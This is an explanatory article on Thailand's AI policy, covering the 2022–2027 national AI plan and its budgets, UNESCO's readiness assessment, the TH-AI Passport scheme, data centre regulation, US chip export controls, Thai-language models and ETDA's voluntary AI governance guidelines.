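# Thailand's AI policy: the national plan, the draft AI law and the UNESCO ethics forum

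## The national AI plan, the bodies that run it and the public response

Thailand's AI policy is based on the Thailand National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027, which the cabinet approved on 26 July 2022. The plan sets the goals, and successive governments have announced their AI budgets as part of it. Thailand has no AI statute, though a state agency published a full draft Act in July 2026. Until parliament passes a law, companies and ministries work under voluntary guidance and general legislation such as the Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 (PDPA).

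Two ministries share responsibility for the national AI plan: the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (the digital ministry) and the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation (the science ministry). The National AI Committee sits above them. The prime minister chairs it, and the top civil servants of the two ministries are its secretaries. According to UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), the committee brings together more than 40 agencies, companies and experts. Two agencies below it do much of the work. The National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre on the science ministry's side, has acted as the plan's secretariat. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), on the digital ministry's side, writes the guidance on AI governance and prepared the draft AI law.

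### Why the government wrote a plan, and what it promised

In *Thailand's AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, an article for the OECD's AI policy website, the plan's drafters say they were pushed by Thailand's results in the Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index, a ranking of governments by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Thailand had compared well with most of Southeast Asia but slipped in 2021. The drafters found that it had scored zero for "vision" because it had no formal national AI strategy. Work on one had begun in 2020, with workshops for agencies and companies, and a working committee took over the draft in February 2021.

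A government can repair a score of that kind by publishing a document, so the numbers that the drafters attached matter more than the vision itself (an "effective ecosystem" for AI by 2027). They set three objectives: to build up people and technology, to create economic growth, and to bring social and environmental benefit. Five strategies serve these, most of them with a figure:

- Prepare society, ethics, law and regulation for AI, and reach at least 600,000 citizens with awareness programmes by the end of 2027.
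- Build national infrastructure, with digital infrastructure spending to rise by 10% a year.
- Improve AI education, and produce more than 30,000 specialists over six years.
- Develop the technology, with at least 100 research prototypes and businesses of "positive social impact" worth a cumulative 48 billion baht (1.3 billion euros) by 2027.
- Promote use, until 600 agencies and businesses have adopted innovative AI.

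The national AI plan covered ten sectors in two phases. The first phase, 2022–23, covered government services, food and agriculture, and health. The second, 2024–27, added manufacturing, education, transport and logistics, finance and trade, tourism and the creative industries, energy and the environment, and public safety and security.

Some of these targets are easy to check, such as the number of prototypes. The 48 billion baht target is harder to check because the article doesn't explain how to decide which businesses have a positive social impact or how to value them. The term "innovative AI" is nearly as vague.

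### The money, through several changes of government

When the plan's second phase began in 2024, Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin had not yet appointed its top body, a new National AI Committee, the Bangkok Post reported that year. Chai Wutiwiwatchai, deputy chairman of the plan's steering committee, estimated that six proposed flagship projects would cost 1.5 billion baht. Of that, 1 billion was to train 30,000 people, which equals the original target for specialists over the whole six-year plan, then two years old. A Thai large language model, ThaiLLM, was estimated to need another 120 million. At a closed hearing at NECTEC, other organisations proposed a tourism data service, a system to catch bank fraud and machine vision for small factories. The head of the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), an agency of the digital ministry, said only that its fund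 could support some of the projects.

Srettha's successor, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, revived the committee in April 2025, with her digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, as vice-chairman, as reported in The Nation's *Thailand establishes National AI Committee to boost competitiveness* (2025). Within a month the committee had set much larger targets, aiming to train at least 10 million AI users, 90,000 AI professionals and 50,000 developers within two years, according to The Nation's *Thailand outlines ambitious AI strategy to become regional hub* (2025). Prasert also said he expected public and private investors, Thai and foreign, to put a combined 500 billion baht or more into infrastructure.

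Later in the year, the committee endorsed the largest public sum, 25 billion baht (US$774 million) for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to ThaiBiz Taiwan's *Thailand approves THB25bn plan to accelerate AI leadership* (2025). Workforce training was to get 6 billion, a set of AI centres of excellence 5 billion, and a National Data Bank 2 billion. The announcement does not break down the other 12 billion. Nine centres were to cover fields from farming and health to Thai language processing and product testing, and a tenth, for AI safety and security, had preliminary approval. Each centre still had to submit a detailed action plan to the committee, due that September.

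Then the government changed again. In June 2026 the leader of the opposition, Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut, complained that the prime minister had not called a meeting of the committee since taking office. If he was right, the country's highest AI body did not meet for at least part of the first year of the planned 25 billion baht in funding.

Activity had resumed by September 2026. On the 7th, the digital ministry announced that Thailand had approved four strategies for two draft successor plans, one for 2027 and one for 2028–2032, according to MLex's *Thailand advances national AI plans with cloud, governance sandbox strategies* (2026). The strategies include a National AI Cloud, an upgrade of the state's LANTA supercomputer line, a National AI Data Bank, a sandbox for testing AI governance, workforce training, and help for Thai AI companies abroad. The data bank had already appeared in the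 plans of May 2025 and in the budget that followed. The committee in charge also approved 12 working groups on subjects such as large language models, finance and health care. The ministry gave no date for finishing either plan. Since the existing plan runs to the end of 2027, the one-year draft presumably revises its final year.

The three announcements from 2024 to 2026 were an estimate (1.5 billion), an expectation (500 billion) and an endorsement (25 billion). None included an account of what agencies had spent so far.

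### UNESCO's readiness assessment

In 2025, UNESCO's assessors examined whether the plan was working. They used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which helps a government check how well prepared it is to carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. The Thai assessment drew on consultations, surveys and in-depth interviews with more than 30 institutions in government, universities, business and civil society. It covered five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The European Union paid for it. NECTEC led the data gathering, and the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy think tank, handled much of the consultation and helped frame the assessment's recommendations.

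NECTEC was therefore collecting evidence on a plan for which it was also the secretariat. That is a reason to discount the praise a little, and probably to give more weight to the criticisms that remained after the process.

The assessment's legal findings mostly concern gaps. The PDPA lets people see, correct and erase their data, but it contains no explicit right to refuse automated decisions about them. A royal decree obliges digital platforms to disclose the key parameters of their algorithms. The assessors found no legal scheme for classifying AI systems by risk, holding anyone accountable for an algorithm's results or providing redress. Agencies may buy AI without an ethical or human-rights check, and they need not tell people when they use it in a decision. Copyright law leaves open whether developers may train models on protected works. In surveys that UNESCO cites, 87.8% of people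 had heard of the PDPA, but only 3.72% understood it well. Complaints to the data protection regulator still tripled in a year, from 204 to 616.

Thailand is short of an estimated 80,000 AI professionals, while the plan set out to produce 30,000. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up 29% of graduates in 2022, a higher share than in Britain or Australia, but the country is weaker in research and government. Spending on research and development was 1.21% of GDP, and the assessors want 2.5% by 2030. Only 0.5% of civil servants are technical staff, and digital training for officials often omits ethics and excludes people outside IT jobs.

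The state has a public data portal and an exchange through which agencies can share records, but quality varies between ministries, and many datasets are out of date, unlabelled or in no standard format. No single enforceable framework governs data sharing between the public and private sectors. Thailand also has no established way to test, audit or certify AI systems. The assessors also noted that developers build most government AI tools in Central Thai, the standard language, which puts ethnic minorities at a disadvantage even where the internet connection is good.

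One complaint about the plan is that it has no proper mechanism for evaluation, which it needs before moving from one phase to the next. The assessors found the government's annual report too general because it gives an overview of achievements without detailed analysis of limits, obstacles or what to improve. Another complaint is that the private sector has too few seats on the National AI Committee given its role in Thai AI. UNESCO recommended a monitoring and evaluation mechanism, along with rules for buying AI, a risk assessment framework and AI ethics in the school curriculum. An evaluation of the 2022 plan is not among the approved items in MLex's summary of the September 2026 decisions.

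### TH-AI Passport

In 2026 the argument over AI spending centred on one scheme, TH-AI Passport. In early June, The Star's *Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (2026) described it as a 1,621-million-baht project (roughly US$50 million) to give five million citizens professional-grade AI tools, and said it had caused controversy before anyone had logged in. Users sign in to a platform called AiPASS and choose among more than 30 models from some 14 developers. RYT9's *TH-AI Passport มาแรง!! ยอดลงทะเบียนล่วงหน้าทะลุ 1 ล้านราย* (2026) lists GPT 5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Thai model, Pathumma, among them. The platform also offers lessons and awards certificates.

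The opposition People's Party wanted the whole project cancelled. Its shadow cabinet laid out its case on 15 June 2026, much of it about the tender (RYT9, June 2026). The party said the terms had changed between a paper for ministers on 10 November 2025 and the public hearing on 15 December. The time allowed for opening registration had fallen from 90 days to 30, the time for starting the service had fallen from 120 days to 90, and the terms now required advertising screens in 1,500 convenience stores. Parliament had been dissolved on 12 December, so the party asked why a caretaker government was rewriting the terms. One of its MPs, Rukchanok Srinork, alleged that the contractor knew in advance that it would win, and pointed to a digital file dated 27 October 2025, two months before bidding opened. Natthaphong threatened to take the matter to the national anti-corruption commission.

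These are one side's allegations, and a file's date can have innocent explanations. The party's policy objection does not depend on the allegations. Pawoot Pongvitayapanu, another of its MPs, argued that spending 1.6 billion baht to rent foreign services would leave little behind, and that the state should buy computing hardware, back Thai models and give innovation coupons to small firms. He also wanted officials to judge such projects by productivity and income rather than the number of accounts handed out.

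The government kept the scheme but revised the contract. In August the digital ministry said that the state would pay only for actual use and that the platform would store and process data in Thailand in line with the PDPA, according to the business daily Bangkokbiznews (August 2026). The price is 24.6951 baht (less than one US dollar) per active user per month. To count as active, a person must use the platform at least once that month, take lessons on it and earn enough points to meet the ministry's criteria, according to RYT9 (September 2026).

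The new terms address much of the complaint about waste. Five million active users would cost about 1.48 billion baht over twelve months, close to the original sum. If everyone registered by mid-September qualified every month, the cost would be closer to 450 million baht a year. But the price per user is a small fraction of what the same developers charge for a personal subscription, so the contractor presumably has to limit heavy use. In June, the People's Party said the ministry had left several questions unanswered, including how much use the tender's terms guaranteed each person.

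Pre-registration opened on 19 August and passed one million sign-ups the next afternoon. By the launch ceremony on 28 August, the total was above 1.3 million, according to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026). The platform opened on 31 August. ONDE had helped by writing to every state agency before the opening and asking the education, science and health ministries to spread the word.

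The number of active users, on which payment depends, is a better measure of use than registrations. Three days after the opening, the contractor had not reported that number to ONDE or given a reason, according to the public broadcaster Thai PBS (September 2026). ONDE's figures to 11 September, published by the news site Post Today (September 2026), still did not include it. They show 1.52 million people registered, 8.7 million prompts and 139,519 certificates for completing a course. That is fewer than six prompts per registered person, and prompts slowed from about a million a day in the first four days to about 590,000 a day in the next eight.

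Even so, TH-AI Passport has produced more usable numbers in two weeks than most of the plan's 2022 targets have in four years. For those targets, and for the 2025 target of 10 million users, the nearest later figures often measure something else:

| Target | Nearest later figure |
|---|---|
| 600,000 citizens reached on AI law and ethics by the end of 2027 | 139,519 TH-AI Passport certificates, for courses in using AI (Post Today) |
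| 30,000 specialists in six years | An estimated shortage of 80,000 professionals (UNESCO) |
| 100 prototypes in six years | No tally in the committee's 2025 announcements |
| 600 organisations using AI | 18% of firms using AI, another 74% preparing to (UNESCO) |
| 48 billion baht of business with social impact by 2027 | No tally in the committee's 2025 announcements |
| 10 million trained AI users within two years (set in May 2025) | 1.52 million people registered for TH-AI Passport (Post Today) |

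The plan's target of 600 organisations seems low. If close to 18% of Thai firms already use AI, the country passed that number some time ago, unless the ministries define AI use much more strictly. The target of 10 million people seems too high, since TH-AI Passport has room for only half that many.

### Enthusiasm and actual use

The rush to register is consistent with polling in Thailand. Ipsos's AI Monitor, a yearly survey across 32 countries, found that 77% of Thai respondents were excited about products and services that use AI, while 61% said these made them nervous (Ipsos, 2026). About 74% saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with an average of 55%. Four in five employed Thais said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, and 64% of workers thought AI could replace their current job within five years. Most respondents (85%) also wanted companies to disclose when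 they use AI.

Nervousness about AI sets Thailand apart from some of its neighbours. In a comparison of Asia-Pacific markets, Ipsos (2026) grouped Thailand with India because both were as positive about AI as the region's enthusiastic markets but much more anxious. Malaysians were less excited than Thais (71%) and also less nervous (53%).

People in the region also tend to trust their governments with AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 54% of respondents across 30 countries in the survey's 2025 edition trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says Southeast Asian countries ranked highest on that question, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. Its highlights give no figure for Thailand, where trust may not be as high as in Singapore.

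All these percentages need careful reading because Ipsos recruits its respondents online and the 2025 edition questioned an average of fewer than 800 adults per country (23,216 in total). Stanford HAI warns, about another online survey in the same chapter, that such samples can over-represent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. The Thai answers are therefore best read as the views of connected, mostly urban Thais.

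Measured use of generative AI in Thailand is much lower than the public mood suggests. At the launch of TH-AI Passport, Xinhua reported, the digital ministry cited data from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute showing that 12.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI in the first three months of 2026, up from 9.1% previously. The worldwide average was 17.8%, and Singapore's share was 63.4%. When the 25-billion-baht budget was announced a year earlier, more than 70% of Thais were said to use AI in daily life already. Both figures may be right, because a broad definition of AI includes search engines, film recommendations and banking apps, while the Microsoft figure counts only people who use generative tools. TH-AI Passport hands out chatbot accounts, so the 12.4% figure, which predates the platform's opening, is the relevant baseline.

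## Data centres, state computing and Thai-language models

Under the national AI plan, spending on digital infrastructure was to rise by 10% a year. In 2025, private companies applied to build 728 billion baht of data centres in Thailand, more than seven times the 2024 figure. The owners or tenants of a data centre decide what runs on its servers, so Thai researchers and model developers gain little from the boom unless they can afford to rent capacity. The main public machine open to them is a supercomputer that dates from 2022.

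### How a data centre gets approved

A foreign company that wants tax incentives applies to the Board of Investment (BOI). Since July 2025 the BOI has sorted data centres into two classes, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Data Center Investments under Thailand's Updated Incentive Criteria* (2026). High-efficiency centres pay no corporate income tax for eight years and other centres pay none for five, whereas before the change every centre approved for incentives qualified for eight. The exemption cannot exceed the value of the investment. To get the longer exemption, a company must show that the centre uses water efficiently and has a good power usage effectiveness (the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers). It must also show benefits to Thailand, such as training, research or work for local suppliers.

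A company that receives incentives still needs land where planning rules allow a data centre, a building permit and a grid connection from a power utility. Until late 2026 companies could pursue these in any order, and no office saw the whole project. On the news site ThaiPublica, kamon (November 2026) reported that the finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, said some applicants had reserved electricity first as a result, and some had obtained building permits in order to sell them on.

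The National Energy Policy Council has since approved security deposits on applications for a grid connection, as Xinhua's *Thailand tightens data center screening against 4-pillar framework* (2026) reported in August. The deposits make it more expensive to reserve power for a project that may never be built. The council also created a separate electricity tariff for data centres, meant to cover the cost of supplying them and expanding the grid so that other consumers do not pay for either.

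### Applications, approvals and running sites

The value of applications depends on whether one counts data centres or the whole digital sector:

| Period | Digital sector (billion baht) | Data centres alone (billion baht) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 243.3 | 98.5 |
| 2025 | 746.2 | 728 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,120 | no separate total |
| January–September 2026 | 1,170 | no separate total |

The Thailand Board of Investment's *Thailand BOI Says 2024 Investment Applications Soar 35% to 10-Year High* gives the sector figure for 2024, and its *Thailand's Investment Applications Reach New Highs in 2025* (2026) gives the one for 2025. Thairath Online's *In 2025, Thailand Attracts Over 720 Billion Baht Investment in Data Centers* (2026) gives the totals for data centres alone. The sector also includes cloud services, so about 240 billion baht is too high a figure for data centres in 2024.

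The half-year figure for 2026 comes from The Next Web's *AI boom drives an 80% surge in foreign investment bids for Thailand* (2026), and the nine-month figure comes from a BOI release carried by newswit (October 2026). If the two are comparable, the third quarter added only about 50 billion baht. That could be a reaction to the government's review of the sector, though whether a quarter looks strong or weak can depend on a few huge applications.

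The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026) puts TikTok's investment in 2026 at US$24.61 billion, or about 810 billion baht. TikTok is very unlikely to have spent that much already, because all BOI-promoted projects, across every industry, spent 796.5 billion baht in the first nine months of the year, according to a later BOI release carried by newswit (November 2026). Digital projects spent 64.2 billion baht in the third quarter, more than seven times as much as a year earlier but still little compared with the value of the applications.

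Between 2024 and August 2026 the BOI approved 42 data centre projects worth 750 billion baht. Thai groups own 15 of them, Chinese groups 10, American groups 5, groups from the United Arab Emirates 4 and Japanese groups 2, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ไทยเร่งจัดสมดุลลงทุน Data center รีเซ็ตเกณฑ์ใหม่ ยึดผลประโยชน์ประเทศ* (2026). The January 2026 approvals included three projects by True Internet Data Center (45.3 billion baht) and two by a joint venture of Gulf, Singtel and AIS (37.2 billion baht). Microsoft has promised more than US$1 billion over two years, and Google opened a cloud region in Bangkok in January. About two-thirds of the 2025 applications were for the eastern provinces of Rayong and Chonburi, according to The Nation's *BOI approves THB 96bn data centre investments for digital hub status*.

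Most of Thailand's data centre projects are not yet operating. About 35 data centres were operating in September 2026, with 49 under construction, 11 more approved and 117 under review, according to Gulf Times' *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules* (2026). In November the BOI counted 57 approved projects, with 17 operating, 20 holding building permits and 20 preparing to invest, according to The Korea Herald's *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centers* (2026). The BOI's count of operating sites is lower, presumably because it leaves out centres that never sought BOI promotion.

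Neither count gives the running capacity in megawatts. The BOI's figure of 3,400 megawatts is the planned computing load of the 42 approved projects, many of which are unfinished, though The Straits Times describes it as existing capacity. The government may not know the running capacity either. In November the cabinet told the digital ministry to build a dashboard showing how many data centres the country has and where they are.

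### The new rules and what prompted them

At the end of 2025 the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), the think tank that worked on the UNESCO readiness assessment, warned that Thailand could lose more from data centres than it gained. By its estimate, reported by Bangkokbiznews, a 100-megawatt centre costs 33 billion baht, much of which leaves the country to pay for imported equipment. The centre needs about 50 people to run it and uses 1,140 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 2,550 million litres of water a year.

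The newspaper equates this with the electricity used by 13 million people and the water used by 1.3 million. Those comparisons look wrong, since they imply that each person uses only about 88 kilowatt-hours a year and five litres of water a day, but the underlying quantities are still large. At TDRI's ratio, the 42 approved projects would need about 1,700 people to run them. The projects' computers alone would need three times the contracted output of the Mae Moh power plant in the north.

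Water is a particular concern in the east, where factories and farms already compete for it. On 5 August 2026 the cabinet approved a 7.2-billion-baht reservoir in Chanthaburi province, partly to supply the eastern industrial zone and its data centres. Officials have also proposed building new centres in Mae Moh, which has a large reservoir built for power generation.

In early September Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul promised "airtight" regulations, and the government asked the builders of the 49 unfinished centres to wait for them before continuing. Danucha Pichayanan, head of the state planning agency, told AFP that the government had no power to suspend the work, but some builders stopped. In the same week the energy ministry said that a Bangkok centre was storing 200,000 litres of diesel underground without permission, and the city's governor said that three proposed centres were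 on hold pending review.

The cabinet approved the new framework on 10 November. It divides data centres into seven tiers by power demand, according to Thai PBS Policy Watch's *จัดระเบียบใหม่ ดาตาเซ็นเตอร์ คุมเข้มผลกระทบ-ใช้น้ำใช้ไฟ*. The two main thresholds are 0.5 megawatts, below which centres are exempt, and 20 megawatts, at or above which they must be in an industrial area and face stricter supervision. Centres in between may stay in commercial districts if they follow an environmental code of practice.

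The proposed standards limit noise at the site boundary to 70 decibels and warming of the surroundings to 1–2 degrees Celsius. They also require operators to recirculate cooling water and test it before discharge. The government still planned to consult on the details. Data centres do not have to produce an environmental impact assessment, so neighbours would rely mainly on these standards for protection.

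How a project fares depends on its date:

- Builders with a permit from before 14 August may continue once a new one-stop service has checked their papers, and they have about a year to meet the code.
- Those who received or applied for a permit after that date go through extra screening.
- Companies that have not started must apply through the one-stop service, which officials expected to open to new applications in early 2027.

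The screening targets brokers. More than 110 applicants had asked for over 30,000 megawatts of electricity, and Ekniti said that at most a quarter of them had real investment plans. New projects must also bring jobs, skills training and business for Thai companies, according to Xinhua's *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026).

WHA, an industrial estate developer, had already objected to judging data centres by employment alone. The BOI similarly argues that demand for servers, cooling and power equipment attracts factories, and that Thai firms can supply and maintain them. That addresses part of TDRI's worry about imports if the data centres buy what those factories make. The BOI's list of investors includes makers of AI servers and power supplies, but it does not show that the data centres buy from them.

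### US controls on AI chips

Data centre owners also depend on US export policy. Since 19 November 2026, high-end Nvidia and AMD processors have needed individual US licences for export to Thailand, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026). The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reported that the rules cover five countries and include conditional exemptions that could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand while other operators' costs rise.

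Nvidia responded within days by telling Dell, Supermicro and other partners to suspend deliveries of servers with its advanced AI processors, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). By early December the freeze had widened to server shipments worldwide, according to the same outlet's *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026).

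Only 5 of the 42 approved projects have American parent companies. If the exemptions work as The Nation suggests, the other 37, including the 15 Thai ones, face a disadvantage. Projects with Chinese owners are probably the most exposed, because the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is also Chinese. It is too early to say whether any company will cancel, but a long halt could slow the boom more than Thailand's own rules, because companies could finish their buildings on time and have no chips to install.

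### Computing that Thai researchers can use

Thailand's national supercomputer, LANTA, belongs to the National Science and Technology Development Agency, of which NECTEC is part. It has 704 Nvidia A100 processors and can perform 8.15 quadrillion calculations a second (8.15 petaflops), according to *LANTA Supercomputer* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. The A100 dates from 2020. In 2022 LANTA was the fastest supercomputer in Southeast Asia and ranked 70th in the world, but by 2025 it had fallen to 199th.

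Public bodies and private companies can both use the LANTA supercomputer. Only legal entities can apply, so a student or an independent developer needs an organisation to apply for them. Prices start at 5,000 baht, and the centre sometimes gives researchers vouchers. LANTA runs medical and environmental work as well as language models. The Pollution Control Department used to need 22 hours to compute a three-day forecast of fine dust, and now gets a seven-day forecast in 45 minutes.

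LANTA is far smaller than the commercial sites. An A100 draws about 400 watts at full load, so LANTA's processors together need roughly 0.3 megawatts, while the approved commercial projects have a planned load of 3,400 megawatts. A Thai start-up may rent some of that commercial capacity, and a nearby server shortens delays, but the start-up pays the owner's price and competes with customers from other countries. It cannot rent capacity in a centre that TikTok fills with its own work. In August the government said it wanted better access to cloud services and AI tools for local firms, start-ups and universities. The conditions that Xinhua listed in November cover jobs, training and local business, but none reserves computing capacity for Thai users.

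In response, the state intends to build more computing capacity of its own through LANTA II and the National AI Cloud, both part of the unfinished successor plans that MLex reported. If LANTA II uses high-end Nvidia or AMD processors, the agency will presumably need an American licence as well.

### Why Thai is hard for general models

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A tokeniser, the program that cuts up the text, usually learns its pieces by starting from single bytes and repeatedly joining the pair that occurs most often in the training data. English dominates that data, so whole English words become single tokens. Thai gets fewer joins, even though it needs more of them, because the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses three bytes for a Thai character and one for an English letter.

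Take ตากลม, which has five characters. Read as ตา กลม it means "round eyes", and as ตาก ลม it means "exposed to the wind". Thai puts no spaces between words, so only the context shows which is right. The number of tokens depends on how much Thai the tokeniser has learned:

1. With no Thai joins at all, the phrase is 15 bytes and therefore 15 tokens.
2. All five characters begin with the same two bytes. Once the tokeniser joins that pair, 10 tokens remain.
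3. When each character has become a single piece, there are 5.
4. When the tokeniser knows the words, there are 2, about the same as for "round eyes" in English.

Providers generally charge by the token, so at the third stage a Thai user pays two and a half times as much for the same phrase and reaches the model's limit on text length sooner. A tokeniser that treats ตาก as a frequent word may also split the phrase in the wrong place when the sentence is about eyes. Newer multilingual models have larger vocabularies and usually avoid the most severe of these problems.

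There is also less Thai text to train models on. *Mangosteen* (2025) describes an open collection of Thai text that started with 202 million documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters designed for Thai reduced them to 25 million, and the finished collection holds 47 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens in all languages, more than 300 times as many.

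### The Thai models

Thai developers mostly start with a foreign model whose parameters anyone can download, then train it further on Thai. SCB 10X, the technology arm of a Thai banking group, built the 8-billion-parameter version of its Typhoon 2 model (2024) on Meta's Llama 3.1. OpenThaiGPT, an open-source project in which NECTEC took part, built version 1.5 on Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba and released a reasoning model in 2025.

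NECTEC then developed Pathumma, an open-source model that handles text, images and audio. BDE's *Deep Dive into Thailand’s AI Readiness* presents it as the next step after OpenThaiGPT. ThaiLLM is meant to be a national foundation model that others can build on. Developers used LANTA for both Pathumma and ThaiLLM.

*Mangosteen* includes a comparison of 8-billion-parameter models after identical instruction training. It covers Typhoon 2, Llama 3.1, the Singaporean SEA-LION v3 and the paper's own WangchanLION v3. The scores are averages over Thai tasks:

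| Model | Understanding | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 52.96 | 48.25 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 64.64 | 50.36 |
| Typhoon 2 | 69.51 | 53.13 |
| WangchanLION v3 | 60.86 | 54.84 |

Extra Thai training raised Typhoon 2's understanding score more than 16 points above Llama's. Most of the gain came from a test of sentiment in Thai social media posts, where the score rose from 34.82 to 62.11. One would expect a model trained mostly on English to miss the slang and tone in such posts. Text generation improved less, by about five points.

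Foreign base models keep improving too, so Thai teams have to repeat the work. *OpenJAI-v1.0* (Trakuekul, Rutherford and colleagues, October 2025) presented a model based on Alibaba's newer Qwen3-14B and reported that it beat both its base and other leading open Thai models.

None of this shows that a Thai model beats the best foreign ones in Thai. The models in the table are small and open, and a ministry choosing a chatbot today can also buy GPT 5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which very likely do better on most general tasks, including those in Thai. TH-AI Passport offers both alongside Pathumma, so the digital ministry could learn a good deal by publishing which models people choose and what they use them for.

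Supporters of national models cite cost, control and local knowledge. The cost argument holds for organisations that run their own servers, because an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision and fits on one of LANTA's processors. The argument is weaker for ordinary users, now that the state pays under 25 baht a month for each active user of TH-AI Passport. The sentiment scores give some support to the local-knowledge argument, and Thai researchers have begun to test it more directly with *WangchanThaiInstruct* (2025), a dataset for culture-aware evaluation.

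The best argument for a government to use OpenThaiGPT is control. BDE says the model reduces reliance on foreign technology, which is only partly true because it is built on a model from Alibaba. But an agency that has downloaded it can keep using it whatever the original developer does, and can process tax records or parliamentary papers without sending them to anyone. Five agencies, including the Revenue Department and the House of Representatives, have been testing OpenThaiGPT. A regular service would need its own servers, in either the existing government cloud or the planned National AI Cloud.

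## ETDA's guidance, the UNESCO forum and Thailand's position in ASEAN

ETDA writes its guidance for any organisation that uses AI, whether it runs OpenThaiGPT on its own servers or rents a foreign chatbot. The guidance is voluntary and draws on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. The government has promised since before 2025 to make it compulsory for its own agencies, but in mid-2026 the main guideline had not yet reached the cabinet.

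### The AI Governance Center

The cabinet approved a national AI ethics guideline in 2021. Its six principles cover competitiveness and sustainable development, compliance with laws and international standards, transparency and accountability, security and privacy, fairness, and reliability. *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes their implementation as limited. Thailand's own contact point submitted the entry, so it is unlikely to overstate the problem.

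ETDA opened an AI Governance Clinic in 2022 to help organisations put such principles into practice. It started with health care, working with NECTEC and two departments of the Ministry of Public Health, according to The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector*. Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, helped develop the clinic. TUM's *Insights from building an AI governance clinic in Thailand* warns that turning principles into practice is hard, especially where money and staff are short.

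The clinic is now the AI Governance Center (AIGC). It writes governance frameworks, advises organisations, publishes research and maintains a network of Thai and foreign experts, according to ETDA. Its clients have included the insurer Thai Life, and it has run sessions for banks and for Chulalongkorn University's medical faculty. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at the centre, said in Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* that many organisations asked whether they could legally and ethically use tools such as ChatGPT. He said Thailand had started with guidance because the technology was changing quickly and too much regulation could disrupt the industry.

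### The guideline for executives

ETDA's *Thailand’s AI Governance Guideline for Executive* (2023), a set of English slides for the people who run organisations, divides the work into three parts.

The first part is an internal structure, in which the organisation sets up an AI governance council with at least one senior executive who has the authority to set direction and provide resources. The council also includes legal, technical and business staff and, if necessary, outside regulators or specialists. An existing ethics board or risk committee can do the same job. The council sets policy, checks that AI systems follow it and evaluates the results, while other staff build and operate the systems.

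The second part is a strategy and a plan for risk. Managers identify where AI would be useful, rank the possible uses by importance and readiness, prepare the data and build a prototype. They also decide how much risk the organisation will accept, and how much control people should keep:

- **Human in the loop:** AI only advises, and people make every decision. ETDA's example is a doctor who uses AI to help with a diagnosis.
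- **Human over the loop:** AI acts by itself, but people can step in, as when a camera system inspects products in a factory.
- **Human out of the loop:** AI acts and people cannot intervene. ETDA's examples are chatbots and product recommendations.

The choice depends on the level of risk, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could put it right and whether a person could realistically intervene. By those criteria, some chatbots do not belong in the last group. AIGC's own 2024 guideline includes an example of a chatbot giving a patient bad medical advice.

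The third part is control of the system from design and data preparation through deployment and monitoring to retirement. The organisation should tell users when they are dealing with AI, explain what the system can and cannot do, and give them a way to report errors.

### How a hospital would apply it

Suppose a provincial hospital wants to buy a system that looks for lung disease in chest X-rays. It could apply the guideline like this:

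1. The director forms a council with a radiologist, an IT manager and a lawyer, or gives the task to the hospital's ethics board.
2. The council writes down what the system is for, such as shortening the wait for a reading, and checks that the hospital has suitable equipment, data and staff.
3. It lists the risks. The system might leak records, or miss disease more often in patients who differ from those in its training data. The council decides what error rate it will accept.
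4. It chooses the level of human control. A missed tumour can kill, and a doctor has time to look at the image, so the doctor makes the diagnosis.
5. Staff test the system on the hospital's own past X-rays, track its errors after it goes into use and withdraw it if they become too frequent.
6. The hospital tells patients about the system and gives them somewhere to complain.

The steps are sensible, but some are hard for a buyer to carry out. The supplier prepared the training data and built the model, so the hospital depends on the supplier for information about both. The hospital can't ask for a Thai certificate either, because UNESCO's assessors found no established way to certify AI systems in the country. ETDA was working on a guideline for buying AI before 2025, according to the Bangkok Post, and UNESCO's assessors were still recommending one that year.

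If the hospital ignores this voluntary guidance, ETDA cannot punish it. The PDPA still covers the patients' records, and a patient who suffers harm can still seek a remedy under general law. A hospital that had recorded its tests would presumably find it easier to defend itself, which is one practical reason to follow the guidance.

### Generative AI and the self-assessment tools

The digital ministry and ETDA issued a second guideline on 30 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations*. The document, AIGC's *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (2024), explains what generative AI is, its benefits, limits and risks, and how to deploy and govern it. AIGC states in the summary that organisations break no law if they ignore the guideline or adopt only part of it.

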